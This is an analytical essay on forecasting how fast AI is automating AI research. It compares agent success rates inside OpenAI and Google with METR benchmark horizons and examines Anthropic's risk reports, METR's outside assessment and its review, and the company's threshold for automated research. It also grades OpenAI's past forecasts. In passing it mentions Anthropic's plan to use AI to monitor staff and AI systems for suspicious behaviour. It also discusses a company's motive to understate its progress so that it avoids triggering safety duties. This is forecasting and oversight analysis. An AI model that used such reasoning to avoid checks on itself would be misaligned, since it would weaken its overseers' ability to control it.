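METR's tasks are self-contained, while a job inside an AI company may depend on a large private codebase and on instructions that leave a lot out. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how their agents do with such jobs, so a forecaster can now roughly compare benchmark horizons with real research work.

### How OpenAI counted successes

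The success rates in OpenAI's report of 6 September cover January to July. OpenAI measured success with an agentic classifier, an AI system that examines each task and labels the outcome. OpenAI kept only the tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine, then grouped them by difficulty, using an estimate of how long each would take a person.

Success rates generally rose over those months, but agents often had human help. In the last six months of the period, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The figures in the November report are stricter because, according to EconoTimes, they count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

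| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This rule probably understates what agents could do alone, because a researcher may step in out of impatience when the agent would have succeeded anyway, which doesn't happen in a benchmark. Dropping the uncertain outcomes probably overstates what agents could do, because a task whose result is hard to establish is likely to be open-ended, and agents tend to do worse on those.

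Chance is a smaller concern. In September OpenAI left out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. A rate of 46% from only 50 independent sessions would have a standard error of seven points, so a change of a few points from one month to the next would mean little, but a rise of 23 points is much harder to explain by chance.

### Better agents or better delegation

OpenAI estimated the success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Because success varies so much by kind of work, the overall rate can rise substantially without any improvement in the agents if they are given more of the work they already do well.

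Suppose researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and the success rate on each never changed. If monitoring grew from 10% to 39% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 46%.

OpenAI warned about this problem. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that the mix of delegated tasks changed between March and October, so the improvement could come from stronger models, better choices about what to delegate, or both. The September report gives a reason to take the warning seriously, because monitoring runs, the category with the 79% success rate, was among those in which agent use grew most between January and August.

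But the same report found that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often, which would tend to lower the overall success rate. Grouping tasks by length removes some of that effect, though two-hour tasks in October could still have been harder than those in March. The published totals aren't enough to determine which effect was larger, but OpenAI could find out by applying October's success rates to March's mix of tasks.

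Measures of activity don't help much with this comparison. The median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the top of the range at $23,000. Agents didn't become four times as capable in those two months. Each researcher was also running more experiments, but OpenAI's supply of computing power had grown too.

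The interviews in the November report are more informative about what agents still lacked. Researchers criticised the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop". They said the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed had come from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### How Naam gets from benchmarks to a ratio of 33

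Naam compares these internal results with what benchmarks imply for the same models. Naam converts a model's ECI score into a METR time horizon at 80% success, then divides that by the length of task at which the company's own agents succeed 80% of the time. The ratio is 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

Google's figure comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists as updated on 13 October 2026. Naam puts the benchmark horizon of the best model on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

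Assuming that Naam used the same internal horizons throughout, the other ratios can be turned back into hours as well.

| Source of the 80% horizon | Implied horizon | Ratio to OpenAI's | Ratio to Google's |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI conversion, same models | 6.6 and 6.2 hours | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 22 and 17 hours | 111 | 114 |
| ECI conversion, best model on 1 September | 26.7 hours | 133 | 177 |

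*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress from the AI Futures Project, has horizons only about three times as long as those from the ECI conversion for the same models. Most of the 111-fold gap is therefore between benchmarks and real work, and it would also be evidence against much more cautious forecasts.

Other evidence from Google is consistent with short internal horizons. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some parts of the work were becoming automated, with people still involved. Corpas (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon devuelve a Google a la pelea por la IA*, reports that some Google employees doubted the model's real performance despite its high benchmark scores.

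### How much of the gap survives the objections

Naam lists three objections from critics. One is that the ECI may be a poor way to estimate a model's time horizon. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If horizons grow tenfold in a year, each point corresponds to a horizon about 18% longer. The 90% interval for one early reasoning model, o1-mini, is five points wide, so the horizon at the top of the interval is about 2.3 times the horizon at the bottom. An ECI error would have to be about 21 points, or a year and a half of progress, to account for a ratio of 33.

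METR's results allow a check that doesn't use the ECI. METR puts the 50% horizon of models such as GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours. Its 80% horizons are much shorter, by a factor of about seven for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5. Dividing 40 hours by seven gives just under 6 hours, close to the 6.6 and 6.2 hours in the table, so the ratios of 33 and 41 don't seem to depend much on the ECI.

The ratios of 133 and 177 do worse on this check. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would imply a 50% horizon of about 180 hours, more than four times what METR found. Either the conversion overestimates the horizon or the best model was far stronger than GPT-6 Astra.

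Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case the ratios of 133 and 177 partly compare one company's best model with work done inside another company. The ratios of 33 and 41 avoid this problem because both sides of the comparison use the same models. A lead could still matter if Anthropic's agents carried their benchmark ability over into real work better than OpenAI's do. Outsiders can't tell whether they do, because Anthropic's main published measure is the share of research work that Claude leads, not a success rate by task length.

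The remaining objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible for any agent, however capable. A researcher may ask for a fix when the fault lies in someone else's system, or for a speed-up that the hardware can't deliver.

One way to estimate the effect is to fit an S-curve like METR's to OpenAI's two October figures, treating each band as a single length near its middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours). The curve gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, reasonably close to Naam's 12. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, agents would have completed 57.5% and 43.75% of the possible ones, and the 80% horizon for the possible tasks would be 44 minutes. Naam's ratio would fall from 33 to about 12. The share of impossible tasks can't be much higher than a fifth among monitoring jobs, since agents completed 79% of them, but it could be higher elsewhere.

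### Three more differences between the tests and the work

Task selection affects both benchmark results and the work agents do inside companies. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because their makers need to grade success mechanically, and that this makes benchmark horizons longer than they would be on typical work. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and presumably avoid those they expect an agent to fail. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of agents' output at OpenAI. The gap between benchmarks and all research work may therefore be larger than the gap between benchmarks and delegated work.

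Most of the gap remains when the success threshold is 50% instead of 80%. On the curve through OpenAI's October figures, the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours, and METR's 40 hours is 18 times that. The 80% ratio is less certain because analysts disagree so much about METR's 80% horizons. Naam's ratio of 33 would fall to about 3 if the reanalysis that put those horizons at a tenth of METR's figures were right, and would rise to 66 if the statistician who got twice METR's figures were right.

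Estimated human times could also be wrong by a large factor. In a separate study of code changes, Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how many human hours each change had taken, and used the median. The models saw the description, the commit messages and a sample of the code, which mostly leave out failed attempts. METR's times for its longest tasks are mostly estimates too.

The two sets of times may also refer to different people. Someone who knows the code might take one hour to do a job that takes a skilled newcomer three hours. If OpenAI's estimates are for people who know the code and METR's times are for newcomers, the same job counts as three times longer on METR's scale, and a ratio of 33 would be 11 after correcting for the difference.

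No single correction removes the gap. Correcting for both impossible tasks and a threefold mismatch in human times would reduce it from 33-fold to about 4-fold, but only if both problems were as large as in these examples and no other error offset them. A gap very probably exists, which also fits METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the code that passes automated tests. It could plausibly be anywhere from a few-fold to several dozen-fold.

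### A gap in level and a gap in growth

If the ratio really is 33 and stays there, the gap is about five doublings. If horizons double every 3.6 months, in about 18 months agents will do at work what they now do on benchmarks. If the doubling time is seven months, that will take about three years. A constant ratio makes the forecast dates later but doesn't change the rate of progress.

A difference in growth rate causes larger forecasting errors. If benchmark horizons doubled every 3.6 months and horizons at work every seven, a ratio of 33 between them would grow to about 100 after one year and 310 after two. Naam argues that something like this is happening. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than in extrapolations from METR's data.

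OpenAI's March and October figures give a rough test of this. An S-curve through each month's two success rates gives the following horizons.

| Success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The bottom row is consistent with Naam's account, and the top row is close to METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, though both rows describe the same agents. The odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, so the curve became flatter. This flattening lengthens the horizon at low success rates and limits its growth at high ones.

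The top row is the best supported, because its horizons lie within or near the bands of two to eight hours. The 80% row is extrapolated from those bands to tasks of about 15 minutes. It is also very sensitive to impossible tasks. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible in both months, its doubling time would fall from 19 months to 6. The objection about impossible tasks therefore matters more for the growth rate than for the level, where it changed the ratio by less than a factor of three.

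So the evidence for a large gap in level is stronger than the evidence for a large gap in growth. The growth rate is even less certain because some of the improvement in every row may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

*AI 2027* shows the same difference between level and growth. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. That is slower than the scenario, but much closer to it than the 111-fold difference in level might suggest. But most of those measures come from outside the companies' research work, so they don't rule out slower growth within it.

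The gap in level matters far more when deciding what to delegate next month, but the gap in growth rate matters more for predicting what agents will do in three years. Going from a 12-minute horizon to an eight-hour working day takes 5.3 doublings, which would take 19 months at METR's latest rate and more than eight years at the rate in the bottom row.

### Adjusting a forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents will complete unaided half the time in autumn 2027. Extending METR's trend from 40 hours gives a benchmark horizon of 130 to 400 hours. At 50% success, the benchmark horizon is currently about 18 times the horizon on work inside the company, so dividing by 18 gives 7 to 22 hours of work.

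Dividing by a fixed ratio assumes that horizons at work grow as fast as those on benchmarks. Using the internal doubling time of 5.0 months instead gives about 12 hours, which is inside the range. The ratio could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and allowing for that widens the range to roughly 4 to 45 hours. This range is wide, but it is far more useful to the forecaster than 130 to 400 hours.

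Predicting the success rate that OpenAI will report may be better than predicting time horizons. On the logit scale, the rate for two-to-four-hour tasks rose by 1.05 from March to October. Another year at the same pace would raise it from 46% to 84%, and half the pace would raise it to 68%. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, the full pace gives 73%. A forecast of 68% to 84% for October 2027 requires no ECI conversion or assumption about METR's tasks, but OpenAI would have to repeat the measurement with the same rules for intervention and uncertain outcomes.

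When a company publishes results for each kind of task, forecasters should extrapolate each kind separately and combine the forecasts using a fixed mix of tasks. The figure for monitoring can't rise much above 79%, while the figure for the code that serves models has much more room to rise. A single trend fitted to the total hides this difference and will give wrong forecasts if researchers start delegating more of the harder work.

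The ratio of 18 or 33 can't be assumed to hold in other professions, because it comes from AI research at two companies, where the staff know the tools unusually well and much of the work is programming. The gap between benchmark results and actual work may be smaller or larger in accounting, and measuring it would require the same kind of record from accounting firms.

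## Judging a company's account of its own progress

OpenAI decided which tasks to count in its success rates, ran the classifier that graded them and chose what to publish. An accounting firm that kept such a record would do the same. A forecaster using figures like these has to work out what the company knows that outsiders don't, what it might gain by distorting the numbers, and how much of the evidence outsiders have seen.

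### How far ahead insiders can see

Buck and Anders use a thought experiment to quantify the advantage of inside knowledge. An outside researcher can either take a job at a leading AI company or have a crystal ball that shows what outsiders will know some months from now. Buck would find the two equally useful if the crystal ball looked 2.5 months ahead. This figure is Buck's judgment, not a measurement, and although the company staff Buck asked gave a similar median, Buck would still like to see a proper survey.

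The estimate covers everything that helps make AI go well, so it doesn't apply directly to forecasting capabilities. Buck thinks the most important thing insiders know is how companies train models to behave safely. Insiders' advantage on capabilities matters less, since companies now release models soon after testing them. But Buck hears industry rumours and talks to company staff all the time, so a forecaster who reads only published work would gain more than Buck would from working at a company.

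Insiders also know less than outsiders may imagine. Like everyone else, they have to wait for news of their competitors, and companies keep some projects secret from their own staff. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised even the people who worked on it, and DeepSeek's V3 seems to have been better than most employees of American AI companies expected.

Sometimes the lead was much longer, as with GPT-4 and o1. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws describe how best to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data, and Buck thinks they would have helped outsiders predict progress.

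How much an insider's lead matters depends on how fast models are improving. If time horizons double every seven months, an insider who is 2.5 months ahead sees horizons about 1.3 times as long as the public ones. If they double every 3.6 months, the same lead gives a factor of 1.6, and a seven-month lead would give a factor of nearly four.

Buck and Anders think AI could widen the lead again by speeding up one company's research until it is well ahead of its rivals. Companies may also sell more finished products, which reveal less about the model underneath. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported on one model that outsiders would not get to use. It appeared to be more powerful than Claude Mythos, then Anthropic's top model.

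### Reasons to overstate and to understate

A company that wants investors or recruits has a reason to make its research look fast. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's core business plan, according to the prospectus for its stock-market listing, is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus plays down the danger.

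Anthropic's best-known figure for its own progress is that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Tom's Hardware points out that the company published its figures, which were unaudited, days after filing to go public. Anthropic itself warns in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

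A company's main reason to understate its progress comes from its own safety rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing the risks of its models, has a threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that there are two ways to meet it. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to observe or expect the pace of capability improvement to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline pace. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

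At the threshold, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and by AI systems, and carry out ambitious security research and systematic alignment assessments. This takes effort and might slow research. A company whose best estimate is close to the threshold of two therefore has some reason to prefer an estimate of 1.9 to one of 2.1.

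Mistakes can bias a company's account of its progress in the same way its motives can. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk. It still agreed with the conclusion, based on its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of such automation. A forecaster who finds a fault in a company's evidence should give that evidence less weight, but shouldn't treat the fault as a reason to believe the company's conclusion is false.

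### The August report in public and in private

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. The report's main claim, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), was that AI assistance had made internal research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

METR also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private figures for one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

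The public wording would have been as true of an estimate of 1.1 as it was of the actual estimate, 1.97. A forecaster who took it to mean 1.5 would have expected Anthropic to make 18 months' worth of progress in a year, when the indicator implied almost 24. The public version also left out Anthropic's view that it might already have passed two. That view mattered more than the estimate because the safety threshold was two.

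None of this shows that Anthropic chose the wording to avoid its safety duties. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company volunteered a lot of new information, some of it alarming. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. METR thinks it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking they had not.

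### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the larger assessment that the review came out of, in which METR examined how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

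The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimates that this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic made about 13 months' worth of progress at the earlier rate in the past year, while 2.9 would mean nearly three years' worth.

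Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could support an argument for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Adding the internal models makes that argument hard to maintain and raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to about 1.9. Here, inside information changed the apparent trend as well as giving early notice of the next score.

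When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Someone forecasting the best score from any company should probably start from 1.4, since Anthropic's pace would include any gains from catching up with its rivals.

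Neither figure should be applied to a trend that already includes the faster period. The 3.6-month doubling time for horizons comes from recent models, so dividing it by 1.9 would count at least some of the acceleration twice.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Their judgment also rested on evidence they could not publish.

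METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it calls that share substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

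That 80% matters because Anthropic defines its threshold against two baselines. One is the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, and the other is the pace Anthropic would expect today without significant help from AI. If progress is exactly twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. The current pace is then twice the first baseline but only about 1.7 times the second. So people who agree on METR's numbers could still disagree about whether Anthropic has reached the threshold.

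### Twelve times faster and twice as fast

Companies and their staff use several multipliers to describe AI's effect on research, and the largest ones are not estimates of how fast models improve.

| Figure for Anthropic | What it measures | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | How much faster staff feel with the best internal model, October 2026 | Emoji votes in informal Slack polls |
| 8 times | Code merged per person per day, second quarter of 2026 | Company records |
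| 4 times | Staff productivity with Claude Mythos | Company's report of staff's estimates |
| 1.9 times | Growth of the company's capability index since October 2025 | Benchmark scores |

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how researchers could work much faster while progress only doubles. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

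Capabilities improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If compute grows as before, doubling the total requires three times as much progress from algorithms. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments, and if these matter equally,

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

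With no extra compute for experiments, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra allows for algorithms improving two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times as much labour. The labour estimate then rises to about ten times, because improvements get harder to find and Anthropic has already been using up the easier ones for months.

Cotra's answer of ten is close to the 12 in the polls, but this is weak confirmation. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's answer depends heavily on the formula. If labour had an exponent of a third instead of a half, tripling the rate would take 27 times as much labour.

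Kwa (2026), also of METR, used the code itself to estimate how much coding agents raise researchers' productivity. If each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, standard economic models imply that the agents alone more than double it. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion, and AI-written code could easily be wordier than code written by people.

A vague claim about productivity can be made testable by asking what the company would accept in place of its AI tools. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares AI assistance with having staff who do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, but without any AI. In the post's view, Anthropic is very unlikely to be indifferent between the two. Someone who writes code four times as fast but spends most of the day in meetings or waiting for experiments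 is far less than four times as productive.

### What outside access does and does not verify

METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions and got more access than it had expected. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, and it could ask staff to explain the numbers. It also learned when most employees first got access to each model, which provides the date needed to place a model that Anthropic never released on a trend line.

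This makes it much less likely that Anthropic invented the acceleration or showed the public only its best results. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, so wishful thinking probably doesn't explain the finding either.

METR had access to records, but it neither requested nor received a chance to test the unreleased models. It might therefore have missed a fault in Anthropic's own tests, such as unusually good elicitation for the newest models. Anthropic could also decline individual requests.

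Readers can check less of the evidence than METR could because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose when a redaction mattered to its findings, so readers at least know where important evidence is missing. METR noted that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own.

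Anthropic's redactions cover evidence that a forecaster most needs. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. The claim about past benchmark scores is therefore much easier to assess than the claims about what caused the acceleration and whether it can continue over the next year.

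Redaction on this scale is avoidable. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered the risk from AI agents inside the companies. Except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. Companies may redact more about how to speed up research because those details are worth more to a competitor.

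### A threshold met by expectation

Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate notice in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | AI speeds up research, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Prospectus | It may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
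| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has missed an acceleration before |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, based on expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two rows are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's expected progress. The claim "met this threshold" is largely an internal projection, though a reader who saw only those words could easily take it for an internal measurement. Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Its forecasts of those models' metrics are among the redacted evidence.

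Anthropic has a good reason to act on a projection. Benchmark scores come after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend may apply its safeguards too late. But the announcement gives forecasters less new information than it appears to, because Cotra had argued four days earlier, from METR's public findings and the policy's text, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Forecasters mainly learn that Anthropic's private forecasts support the same conclusion.

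Between the first two versions of the prospectus, Anthropic went from warning that it might miss an acceleration to acknowledging that it had done so in the past. Insiders recognised the acceleration late even though they had the data.

### What companies have to disclose

Disclosure laws fill little of this gap. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Buck and Anders say these are due every three months. The law doesn't require companies to publish benchmark scores for unreleased models or predictions about their next model.

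The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, comes closer to requiring a forecast. Signatories estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached so far, and explain their assumptions. These estimates go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

Neither set of rules would have required Anthropic to publish the 1.97 figure. A forecaster who wants such evidence has to look in risk reports, outside reviews and investor filings, where companies disclose some of it for other reasons.

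### Questions to put to a company's claim

1. Is it a measurement, a projection or a target? If a company "expects" something, ask for a date, a probability and a result that would prove it wrong.

2. What got faster? Code output, staff productivity and model capability can differ by a factor of six at the same company.

3. Faster than when? A slow baseline makes the same recent progress look like a larger acceleration. Try moving the start date by a few months if the data are public.

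4. Which models are in the trend? Ask whether it includes unreleased ones, and whether the result survives when other companies' models are added.

5. How much of the change comes from AI? More staff and more compute also speed up research, and a company can't keep increasing them at any rate it likes.

6. Does the range include the analyst's choices? If it reflects only measurement error, it is too narrow.

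7. Who outside the company saw the evidence? Find out whether they tested the models or only read records, who paid them, and which conclusions depend on something they couldn't publish.

8. What happens to the company if the number is slightly higher or lower? Be most careful with phrases such as "less than two" when the company's duties change at two.

9. How did the company word the claim last time? Compare successive versions of the same document, including what the company deleted.

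10. What should outsiders see if the claim is true? A faster pace inside a company should eventually appear in the scores of the models it releases. If it doesn't, the company may be holding its best models back, or its internal measure may not track what public tests measure.

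## How companies' forecasts have turned out

A company's past forecasts can help a reader judge its next one only if someone can tell whether they came true. This is easy for a single training run, which produces a number to compare with the forecast, but much harder when the company predicts the date of a milestone such as "research intern" or "powerful AI".

### Predicting GPT-4 from smaller models

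The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions that OpenAI made about GPT-4, based on much smaller models trained with the same methods.

One was of GPT-4's final loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It took models trained with a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power or less, and fitted this curve to their losses:

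L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computing power used in training and c is the loss that would remain however large C became. Since b is negative, the rest of the loss shrinks as C grows. If each tenfold increase in computing power removed 10% of that shrinking part, four such increases, or 10,000-fold in all, would leave 0.9⁴ of it, or 66%. OpenAI's prediction, made shortly after the GPT-4 run began and without using any partial results, was very accurate.

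Loss doesn't show directly what a model can do, so OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks. It found that the smaller models roughly followed

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = αC^(−k)

The left side is zero for a model that always succeeds, and it grows as pass rates fall. If k were 0.1, a thousandfold increase in computing power would halve the left side. A drop from 2 to 1, for example, would raise the typical pass rate (the geometric mean) from 14% to 37%. Like the logit line for GDPval, this curve can never predict a pass rate above 100%.

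The formula fails for a problem that a small model never solves, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. It registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. They were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The method gives no prediction for problems that small models can't solve, and those matter most to someone worried about new abilities.

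A trend in small models can also reverse in larger ones. OpenAI's example is Hindsight Neglect, a task in which models judge whether a past bet was sensible, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger. Extending that trend would have led forecasters to expect GPT-4 to fail, but it did much better.

OpenAI published these predictions after it knew the results, and it judged their accuracy itself. The GPT-4 Technical Report contains no forecasts for the exams it used to show GPT-4's abilities. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. A reader who knew the predicted loss in advance could only have guessed at that jump.

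Later research explains part of the difficulty. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that models give to wrong answers. Suppose a smaller model gives the correct option a probability of 30% and a larger one gives it 40%. If the most likely wrong option stays at 25%, both models answer correctly. If it rises to 45%, the larger model gets the question wrong, even though it gives the correct option a higher probability than the smaller model does. Forecasters therefore have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

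The GPT-4 predictions also relied on the same training methods at every model size. Next year's models may use methods that nobody has tried on small ones, so this success is weak evidence that a company can predict its models a year or two ahead. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register predictions for more abilities before large training runs began, but its best-known later targets were not predictions of this kind.

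### The automated research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI (2025) said it aimed to build an AI research intern by September 2026 and an AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called both dates "plausible", and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that they could be quite wrong. In a written summary quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, Altman added that the systems would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs and that "we may totally fail at this goal".

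On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared the intern goal met, "according to our measurements". By then the description of the intern had changed twice.

| When | What the intern would do |
|---|---|
| October 2025, livestream | "Meaningfully accelerate our researchers", using a significant amount of computing power |
| Spring 2026, interview with Pachocki | Take on tasks that would take a person a few days |
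| September 2026, OpenAI's announcement | Do "well-defined" research tasks "under human direction", some of them long enough to occupy a skilled researcher for "a few days" |

The spring version, from The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, shows that OpenAI had settled on "a few days" months before the deadline and did not choose that length to fit the final results. But OpenAI added "well-defined" and "under human direction" in September, and both make the goal easier to reach. None of the versions gives a success rate, so the last version, read literally, could cover a system that completes only some of the tasks that take a few days.

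Whether the forecast came true depends on how one fills those gaps. METR's 50% horizon for models such as GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours, or five working days, which would be enough. But extending the curve through OpenAI's own success rates for October to a task of 24 working hours gives a success rate of about 18% without human help. That extrapolates well beyond the longest tasks in the data, but the forecast would still very probably have failed if it required unaided success half the time. It might have passed if it allowed as much supervision as a human intern gets.

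A direct comparison with human interns would be more informative. Before the deadline, The Information reported that Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. This is one employee's preference, but it does compare the model with an intern.

*OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (Gear Live, 2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published the assessment. It is fair to say that OpenAI met a loosely worded target on time. It may well have also met its original aim of meaningfully accelerating researchers, but the evidence in its September post is mainly measures of activity and staff impressions.

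The target was also less ambitious than it may have sounded. In the livestream, Pachocki said models could then do tasks that take people about five hours. Going from five hours to three eight-hour days takes 2.3 doublings, so meeting the deadline required one doubling every four and a half months. That is faster than METR's old seven-month trend but slower than the 3.6-month doubling time it measured in 2026.

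### The automated researcher

OpenAI's target for March 2028 has the same problem. In the livestream, Pachocki described a "fully automated AI researcher" and a system that could complete larger research projects on its own. By spring, according to The Decoder, OpenAI was planning a system of many agents that could work independently on complex problems in fields from mathematics and biology to economics and politics, with people setting the goals. In September, OpenAI described a researcher that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as intended.

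A system could satisfy the September description even if it couldn't do any biology or couldn't finish a large project alone. Neither the livestream nor the September post includes a test of whether a system has met the goal. A forecaster should therefore give one probability that OpenAI announces success by March 2028 and another that its system can do what Pachocki originally described. After the announcement about the intern, the first should be noticeably higher than the second.

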